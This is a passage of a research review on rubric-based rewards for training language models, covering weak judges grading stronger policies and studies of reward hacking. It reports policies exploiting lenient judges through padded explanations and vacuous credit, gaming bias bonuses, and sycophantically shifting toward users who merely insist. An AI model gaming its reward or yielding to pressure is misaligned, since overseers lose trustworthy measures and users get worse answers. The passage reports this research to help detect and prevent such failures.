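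Checking the result is also hard. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can respond to an instruction about a standpoint without representing that standpoint faithfully. In one domain that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined, models made about equally accurate final decisions even though their reasoning differed greatly in how well it followed an organisation's policy. A developer who checked only the decisions would have missed this difference.

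A steerable policy may also side with the user. As a stress test, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations in which a user stated an opinion and then insisted on it without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73% of the time. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, did so 81% of the time. The exact rates matter little, because this was a stress test and both models are now out of date. But a parent who wants to hear that the baby is fine should not get a different medical standard by insisting.

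### Answers that present several views

A policy can also describe the disagreement in its answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. A rubric could reward it directly, with a criterion such as "explains why some doctors recommend surgery and others recommend waiting". *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models that each represented a community.

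Presenting several reasonable views in one answer works well for a patient who has weeks to choose between two treatments, but badly for the parent of a feverish baby, who needs to know what to do tonight. It can also create false balance by giving a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that answers could state how much support each view has, but note that the models of the time were bad at this. Experts can also disagree about which views are reasonable enough to include.

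### Withholding the reward

The most cautious option is to give no reward where experts disagree. Deleting contested criteria is one way to do this, but it acts as a consensus filter, which favours whoever wanted the criterion gone. Skipping any comparison that the agreed criteria don't settle favours neither side, but it discards data. Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to HUMAINE as to MultiPref, and on HUMAINE it settled 78% of 30,425 comparisons.

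Adding the limits of 0.20 and 0.40 on each weight settled another 2.5% of them. Where people had an overall preference, these extra verdicts contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts under the strict rule. The unsettled cases involved criteria that conflicted or tied, and disagreement among experts would presumably leave more cases unsettled.

Withholding reward from criteria that experts dispute doesn't make the policy neutral on them. It must still respond when a parent asks about a fever, and its behaviour on the disputed points then depends on its earlier training and on whatever the undisputed criteria happen to encourage.

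### When a single standard is better

All of these alternatives make sense only if the minority's view is worth preserving, and on a question of fact it may be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism matters less where there is a single correct objective. If three doctors calculate different doses of sodium bicarbonate from the same formula, a policy shouldn't offer all three.

Combining judgments can improve accuracy. Dietrich and List recall that in 1907 Francis Galton reported on about 800 people at a country fair who had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75%, while the average person's error was much larger. Condorcet's jury theorem explains the equivalent result for yes-or-no questions. If 11 experts are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right 92%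 of the time.

As with the law professors' grades, however, a larger panel won't correct an error the experts share. Dietrich and List mention that when people tend to err in a known direction, a cut-off other than the median can work better. If doctors usually underestimate a risk, a developer could use the estimate that only a quarter of them exceed.

The argument for a single safety standard holds even when nobody knows who is right. A missed emergency can kill a baby, while an unnecessary trip usually takes up a family's evening. So it makes sense to set one strict minimum that no user can switch off by choosing another standpoint, and to let views vary above it. The developer could still let users choose the tone, or how much detail they get about fluids.

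But somebody has to decide what belongs in that minimum. If developers label too many criteria as safety criteria, they can use the label to dismiss reasonable dissent. Pooling experts' estimates can establish how often a baby's fever is serious, but not how many unnecessary trips are justified to catch one emergency.

A developer who wants to err on the side of caution can have the aggregation rule take the highest weight any doctor proposes for urgent care. If the proposals are 8, 9 and 12, the rule uses 12, and the urgent-care answer scores highest. The most cautious doctor therefore decides, and if somebody types 120 by mistake, the rule uses 120. But the rule fits on one line, and a doctor who thinks it sends too many families to hospital can see exactly what to object to.

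## Can a weaker model grade a stronger one if it is given a good rubric?

After the doctors settle on a fever rubric, a judge still has to apply it to every answer the policy writes, and developers prefer a small, cheap judge. If the policy keeps improving, even the best judge available may end up weaker than the policy. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) takes the natural view that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. Much of the interest in rubric rewards comes from the hope that a good rubric will let a weaker judge grade such answers.

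### The hopeful argument

A weaker model might be able to grade a stronger one because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. A model that would give poor advice about a feverish baby may still recognise good advice. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the "generator-verifier gap".

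A rubric makes checking easier still, because it replaces one hard question with several small ones. Deciding whether the advice is good takes medical judgment, but deciding whether it explains how to take a temperature mostly takes careful reading. Splitting the question also averages out some of the judge's random mistakes. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and have the same variance τ², the error in the weighted reward has variance

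$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

With equal weights, *M*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of criteria. The fever rubric's weights of 10, 4, 3 and 3 give an *M*<sub>eff</sub> of 400/134, or about 3, so its four criteria reduce noise about as much as three equally weighted ones would. As with a panel of experts, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the verdicts share.

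Finally, a reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. A judge with little medical knowledge can't determine whether the patient with acidosis should get 150 or 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours. If the reference answer is 150, the judge only has to check whether the policy's answer gives the same number.

### An exam with the answers supplied

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this argument on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from mathematics to civics. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the exam papers once and extracted the marking criteria and any official answers. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort each, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set of official answers. Each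 of these six model configurations then graded all eight sets three times, giving 3,456 verdicts in total.

The choice of judge made almost no difference to the scores. Across the six sets that models had written, which answer was being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and which judge graded it explained 0.2%. Extra reasoning while answering raised Luna's marks from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but extra reasoning while grading changed the marks judges gave by at most 0.006. Lin also tried GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as judges, and their marks were no further from the cheap judges' consensus than the cheap judges' own marks were.

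To find out why, Lin removed parts of the guidance for twelve of the questions. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It is 1 if the judges are interchangeable and 0 if the score depends only on who is grading.

| What the judge saw besides the question | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
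| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less reliable and more generous, by 0.074 of full marks on average, and judges that reasoned more now stayed closer to the original marks. Grading stayed reliable on a mathematics question and a civics question because a judge could work out the answers for itself. On questions that it could check only against the official answer, the spread between the six writers' marks shrank to about a third. That would be a serious problem in training, since GRPO magnifies any differences that remain in a group, including noise.

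So the small judges relied on the ability of whoever supplied the answer, in this case the examiners. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, but the results suggest that grading these questions required an answer key much more than criteria.

The study's conditions favoured weak judges. Nine of the twelve questions in the last experiment had official answers, and nobody trained a policy against the judges, so the models' answers weren't written to exploit the judges' weaknesses. The judges were the same models that wrote the answers, so none was much weaker than the model it graded. No human marked the models' answers. The judges gave the official answers 99% of full marks, but they could see those answers while grading.

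The essay results are a reason for caution, because the judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same marks whatever guidance they had, even a scale with 26 levels. Without human markers, we can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

### Training with smaller judges

A judge can be reliable on an exam without being good enough to train on. Gunjal and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policy with judges of several sizes. Each judge gave an overall rating, either with the rubric in front of it or as a holistic judgment without one. The table shows how the trained policies scored on medical questions:

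| Judge | With the rubric | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the smallest judge most. Training with that judge and a rubric produced a better policy than training with any of the larger judges without one. But the smallest judge also did better than the two larger Qwen judges when all three had the rubric, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. The smallest judge was the same size as the policy, so this is not evidence about judges weaker than the model they grade.

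A second experiment tested judges without training anything. It used 3,027 pairs, each with an answer that doctors had approved and a copy that another model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better answer, and the smallest again gained the most. This is encouraging, but a deliberately damaged answer may be easier to spot than the mistakes of a policy that knows more than the judge.

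Gunjal and colleagues also varied what the judge and the rubric author knew. They trained policies on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations from it:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Holistic judgment | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer, with no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
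| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

As in the exam study, a reference answer helped a lot, but criteria also helped, even when the rubric author had no reference answer. In a related test, a policy trained with rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote without reference answers scored 31.9%. The difference from Lin's result probably comes from the task. An exam question often has one right answer, while a medical conversation can go well in many ways, and a single reference answer doesn't show which of its features matter.

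HealthBench may overstate how good these policies are, because it also grades with rubrics, and a policy that has learned to cover typical rubric items should do well on it. In the main experiments, gpt-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is a better check. There the best rubric reward still beat holistic judgment, by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

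### Showing the judge what the policy can't see

A developer can also give the judge the source that the answer should agree with. Bhattarai and colleagues had a model turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a rubric of five to ten criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question, while the judge also saw the rubric and the source passage. Because the policy couldn't copy from the passage, it had to improve its score using what it had learned.

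On questions held back from training, the policy's average reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Ordinary training on example answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. However, the judge used in training also produced these scores. The researchers had no human graders or second judge to compare it with, and they say they therefore can't rule out reward hacking.

Tests with fixed answers showed smaller gains:

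| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

GPQA questions have four options, so the policy began at about the level of guessing. Some of its gain may come from better scientific reasoning, and some may come from learning to commit to a clear answer. These figures come from a single training run. The judge had 20 billion parameters and was larger than the policy, so the study shows what extra information can do for a judge but doesn't test a judge weaker than the policy.

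Sometimes the extra information is hindsight. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on hospital care, describes a judge that can read what later happened to the patient, while the policy sees only the record up to the moment of decision. The judge therefore doesn't have to predict how the patient will respond. But the later record shows only what followed the treatment the patient received, so it may be a poor guide for grading a policy that recommends a different treatment.

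Tools can make up for other weaknesses. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge can run up to three short programs while grading an answer, which should help where a small model would miscount or miscalculate.

### A judge that falls behind

Goel and colleagues came closer to testing a judge weaker than its policy. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The two started out equal, but only the policy improved during training.

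The judge's advantage was information from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and extracted a research goal, a reference solution and 15 candidate criteria, and Claude-4-Sonnet kept the best ten criteria. The judge saw these criteria, the reference solution and seven general guidelines, such as that the plan be specific and have no overlooked flaws. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven guidelines.

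The researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts to check whether the plans had really improved. The experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three experts assessing each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. They also judged 84% of the rubrics' criteria to be necessary for a good plan. Because the experts had no part in the training, this is the best evidence in any of these studies that a policy can improve under a judge no stronger than itself.

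The improvement was uneven, though. Experts preferred the trained model's plans 72.5% of the time for soundness but only 36.4% for feasibility. Its plans were more thorough and more complicated.

Stronger models partly confirmed the gain. A jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet scored the trained models' plans 12–22% higher in relative terms across machine learning, medicine and other sciences. The jury agreed only weakly with the experts on individual plans (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so its average scores are more informative than its individual judgments. During training, the frozen judge's scores kept rising, but after about 120 updates the scores from Claude-4-Sonnet began to diverge from them, so the researchers used the version from update 100. Without a stronger grader, they would have needed another way to tell when to stop.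 No stronger grader exists for a policy at the frontier, and the researchers say human experts would then have to do these checks.

Experiments on a smaller policy, with 4 billion parameters, show where the gains came from. Claude-4-Sonnet graded all the results:

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Copying the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Rubric reward, 4B judge | 21.7% |
| Rubric reward, 4B judge without the reference solution | 20.0% |
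| Rubric reward, 30B judge | 23.3% |
| Rubric reward, 30B judge, no penalty for moving away from the starting policy | 29.7% |

A judge of the policy's own size produced most of the improvement that the larger judge did, although the runs with the larger judge were also longer. Removing the reference solution lowered the score by less than two points. The reference solutions here were vague summaries that met only 24.1% of the criteria, which may be why this result appears to contradict Lin's. Most of the useful knowledge from each paper was in the criteria. Together, the studies suggest that a weak judge needs knowledge from somewhere else, which can be an answer, a source document or a well-informed list of criteria.

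### A limit on checking with weak judges

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how far weak judges can replace experts. In the paper's setting, each of a model's answers either passes or fails, and a developer wants to know what share pass. Expert verdicts are assumed to be correct, but they cost more than the judge's, which are sometimes wrong.

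Relying on the judge alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. It therefore scores A at 90 and B at 85, although their true scores are 90 and 95.

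The usual remedy is to have experts grade a random sample of the answers, and then correct for the judge's average error:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

The corrected estimate is the judge's average verdict on *N* answers plus the average of the experts' verdict *s* minus the judge's verdict *s̃* on *n* other answers that both graded. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, but passes 5 more than the experts do in a separate sample of 100, the corrected estimate is 75%.

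This estimate is right on average, but its precision depends on how many answers the experts grade. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best version of the correction, *n* expert verdicts are worth as much as *n*/(1 − ρ²) would be without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction that is right on average can more than double the value of the expert verdicts. The developer then needs at least half as many expert verdicts as without the judge for the same precision, however many verdicts the judge gives.

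A rough calculation shows how the limit works for a model whose answers are good 90% of the time. It assumes that the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails:

| Share of the judge's verdicts that are right | What 100 expert verdicts are worth |
|---|---|
| 80% | 101 |
| 90% | 125 |
| 95% | 209 |
| 98% | 476 |

The theorem applies to the first two rows, where the judge is right no more often than the model. It treats the judge as a black box, so it also covers judges that use a rubric. But the limit depends on how often the judge's verdicts are right, and a reference answer can raise that from 80% to 98% without making the judge any better at answering the question itself. A judge with good reference answers can therefore avoid the limit for a while. The limit applies again once 98% of the policy's answers are good, because the judge in the last row is then no more accurate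 than the policy.

The theorem is about measuring a model, and training requires less of a judge than measurement does. Under GRPO, a judge that is equally harsh on every answer to a prompt does no damage. A weaker judge might therefore still improve a policy, but the theorem limits how much a developer can save when checking whether it did.

In experiments on a multiple-choice test and a chat benchmark, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. They also show that a judge that agrees with experts on 85% of answers can still misstate a model's score by 15 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart.

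Later work has looked for better corrections. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the judge's rates of false passes and correct passes into the estimate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a cheap judge usually cost less than using a frontier judge to find the best few items in a set. It also reports that only the frontier judge was worth paying for to get the last few points of accuracy.

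### An older experiment with weak supervisors

Researchers at OpenAI studied the same problem before rubric rewards became common. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for humans who supervise a model more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, without correcting the labels' mistakes, and measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

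$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% after training on correct labels but 75% after training on the weak model's labels, then training on the weak labels has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, it recovered roughly half. Adding a training term that encouraged the strong model to make confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. But the results were poor for predicting which chat answers people prefer, the tested task closest to judging.

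The weak labels worked because the strong model already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only had to bring it out. Rubric rewards are supposed to work because checking an answer is easier than producing one, but both explanations can be true. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may mainly have brought out planning abilities the policy already had.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, concludes that the weak model must perform well on new cases and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the strong model shouldn't train on its labels for too long. The limit on training resembles the co-scientist result, where the best version came from before the end of training. Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiment might be too easy, because GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already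 do these tasks. A model with superhuman abilities would have no such examples.

### Which tasks suit a weak judge?

The case for using a weaker model as the grader is strongest when somebody already knows what a good answer contains and the grader only has to look for it. Exam questions, dose calculations and questions about a document fit this description. Research plans fit it less well, but a published paper can still supply criteria that its authors learned through difficult experience. Bhattarai and colleagues recommend the method where quality divides naturally into checkable parts and the extra information is easy to provide, and advise against it where quality is "genuinely holistic". Lin's essays may be an example of the latter.

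A reference answer helps a weak judge less when there are several right answers. The judge may fail a policy that reaches a correct conclusion in a different way, because it can't tell an original solution from a mistake. The German examiners who must accept any defensible legal argument need to understand the law well enough to recognise one. The problem grows as the policy improves, since a policy that finds a better treatment than the one in the reference answer will look wrong. For some tasks, nobody can write a reference answer.

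Checking work can also be harder than producing it. Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman model writing a million lines of complicated code that people couldn't reliably review. A rubric can divide the review into smaller questions, but one of them must be whether the code contains anything dangerous, and answering that requires understanding all the code.

Criteria about what an answer must not contain have the same problem on a smaller scale. A weak judge can check whether an answer recommends urgent care for the baby. But if the answer also recommends an unfamiliar medicine, the judge can apply a criterion such as "contains no unsafe advice" only if it can recognize that the medicine is unsafe for babies. The rubric's author may never have thought to list it.

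## What does a policy learn when the judge or the rubric is flawed?

A judge that overlooks an unsafe medicine in an answer does more damage in training than in a test. GRPO reinforces the answers the judge overrates, so after a few hundred updates the policy may make the same mistake routinely. Researchers call this reward hacking, though it requires no intention to cheat. The training reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

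Sometimes the judge credits something that the answer doesn't contain. For example, it may mark "Ask the baby's age" as met because the answer says that treatment depends on age. In other cases, the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important. The fever rubric, for example, doesn't penalize an answer for putting the advice about urgent care after two pages of tips. A better judge would mark the age criterion as unmet, but it would still give full credit for the urgent care advice.

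### Credit for things the answer doesn't say

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a policy with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each set of prompts, they did one run with a weak judge, gpt-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues had used gpt-4o-mini as the judge in their main experiments.

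A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Its verdicts had no effect on training. Every 25 updates, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

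$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here *w<sub>i,k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k* for prompt *i*. *N<sub>i,k</sub>* is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and *J<sub>i,k</sub>* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it; both are 0 otherwise. Suppose the fever policy newly earns credit for advising fluids (weight 4) and for asking the baby's age (weight 3), but all three panel models reject the age criterion because the response never asks. The exploitation rate is then 3/7, or about 43%.

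| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

This was hard to foresee from the weak judge's accuracy before training. The judge agreed with the panel on five out of six medical verdicts, yet by the end of training nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong by the panel's standard. An accuracy test checks the judge on answers the policy already writes, but training shifts the policy towards answers the judge overrates.

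The 65% covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that most of the policy's reward was false. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training, then fell to 0.36. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy at first and then made it slightly worse, while the training reward kept rising. HealthBench scores followed the same course under the weak judge, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates and then losing about a fifth of that gain. Under the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

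The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel models and the strong judge had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, while gpt-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. A gap of about five points in agreement with experts therefore accompanied a very large difference in what the policies learned. The panel models may also share mistakes, which their agreement would hide. The exploitation rate counts a credit as wrong only if all three panel models reject it, so it probably misses some errors.

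### What the judge gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had language models sort them by the kind of mistake. The fever examples here are invented:

- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires the answer to advise fluids and describe the signs of dehydration, and the judge accepts fluids alone.
- **Reading in something unstated (34.6%).** The answer calls the fever "potentially serious", and the judge treats this as advice to go to urgent care.
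- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The criterion requires an explanation of how to take a temperature, and the judge accepts a remark about what counts as a high one.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Rubric authors can prevent some of these mistakes. Scale AI's own rule for PRBench, that each criterion should cover one aspect of the answer, would remove many of the chances to give credit for a partly met criterion, but it wouldn't stop a judge from inferring things the answer doesn't state.

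Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested directly how much a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion while keeping the general statements around it. For comparison, it made a second version of each answer that kept the required content and lost the general statements. The table shows how often each judge still gave credit:

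| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

So deleting the content a criterion asked for usually made no difference to the verdict. Some of the retained credit may be correct, if GPT-5.5 left traces of that content, but that can hardly explain figures this high. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

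Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". Under GRPO, removing one such credit can change an answer's advantage from positive to negative. When they trained Qwen3-8B with either of these judges, the training reward rose while the policy's scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

One remedy has the judge give each criterion three scores and use only the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Together with other changes, including revising the rubrics during training, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the three scores.

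### Which errors do the damage?

When other models check a judge's grades, some doubt remains about which is right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task in which a program can compute the correct grade. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. Only 124,416 combinations exist, so the researchers could work out exactly which features had determined each decision. The true reward measures how well the features cited in an explanation match those that determined the decision.

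They then trained the policy with deliberately flawed checkers and tracked the true reward alongside. It started at 0.731:

| What the checker does | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| Grades exactly | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 (two runs) |
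| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The checker in the second row never penalises an irrelevant feature, so an explanation that cites all ten always passes. The policy learned to pad its explanations. In the first of the two runs, they went from citing about six features to seven or eight, and the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. With the checker in the third row, nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 updates taught the policy nothing.

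The outdated checker often misjudged an explanation's absolute quality, but it did no measurable harm. It still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring "selection error", how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, before training. They also found that lenient checkers did more than twice as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of misranking. The policy can exploit a lenient checker, while a strict one mostly wastes effort by rejecting good work.

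The size of these effects is uncertain. The padding lowered true reward every time, but by 0.218 in the original setup and only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repeats with other software and models. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Scale AI's results are also consistent with leniency, since gpt-4o-mini wrongly passed 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

The language model in the last row did well, but it had the easy task of identifying the features an explanation cited. Its result comes from a single run and is weak evidence of how well a judge can decide whether medical advice is clear.

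*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge with a deliberately added bias. Its testbed, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detects a chosen trait in the answer. The traits were particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a set format. CHERRL records the ordinary rubric score separately, so the researchers could see when the policy, Qwen3-4B, began to exploit the bonus. It did so in six of the eight combinations of trait and dataset.

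The hacking began after 68 to 478 updates, and tended to begin sooner when the trait already correlated with good answers early in training. Self-praise, which correlated with worse answers, took the longest to be exploited but did the most harm. On HealthBench, training without any bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large and artificial, so these timings may not carry over to ordinary judges. But if the pattern holds, a judge's bias toward long answers would be among the first a policy exploits, because thorough answers tend to be long.

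### Would a second judge help?

A developer could require two judges to agree before a criterion earns credit. This makes the reward stricter, which the access-control results suggest is safer. It also removes any mistake that only one judge makes, but does little about mistakes they share.

The deletion test gives a rough idea of how much false credit would remain if both judges had to agree. After the deletion, GPT-4o-mini kept 82.0% of its credits and GPT-5.4-mini kept 69.8%. If both had credited the same original answers, they must both have kept the credit on at least 51.8% of them (82.0 + 69.8 − 100), or about 57% if their mistakes were independent. Requiring agreement would therefore still give credit for missing content more than half the time, and it would mean running two models on every answer.

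Mahmoud and colleagues also found that their weak and strong judges failed in the same ways and in the same proportions, which is a reason to expect judges to share mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that combining several preference-based reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Adding judges also doesn't change the rubric they all apply.

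### Knowing when to stop

If a policy improves at first and then gets worse, a developer can limit the damage by stopping training in time. The developer can't tell when to stop from the training reward, because under the weak judge it was still at or near its peak when training ended. Goel and colleagues relied on a stronger model to choose their stopping point, but a panel of frontier models is expensive and not always available.

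Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other model. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers. Then they calculated how probable those same answers would be if the policy hadn't seen the rubric. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } o}$$

Here *o* is an answer the policy wrote when given the rubric *C*, *x* is the prompt, and *π* is the probability the policy assigns to the answer. The gap is normally negative. The closer it is to zero, the more the policy's answers without the rubric resemble those it writes with it. In the four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other.

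The signal works because the policy could already satisfy most criteria when given the rubric. Before any training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, about twice its highest score without it. The signal may be much less useful for tasks the policy can't do even with the rubric. The benefit was also modest. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

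Wang and colleagues instead had an AI agent search the training logs for signs of hacking. The agent could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores but didn't know which trait earned the bonus. By comparing early answers with late ones, it placed the start of the hacking within six updates of the researchers' estimated range in all six runs. Simpler monitors that examined one training step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

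A more basic limitation is that the gap only measures how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, so a developer who trusted it would have concluded that training was going well.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Neither method produced a tie in 432 cases. In 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubrics and the untrained model without them, while the reverse happened in eight.

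The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy learned to write answers nearly three times as long, which covered more material but contained more mistakes. When a weaker judge supplied the reward, the overall rating fell about twice as far or more in both medicine and science.

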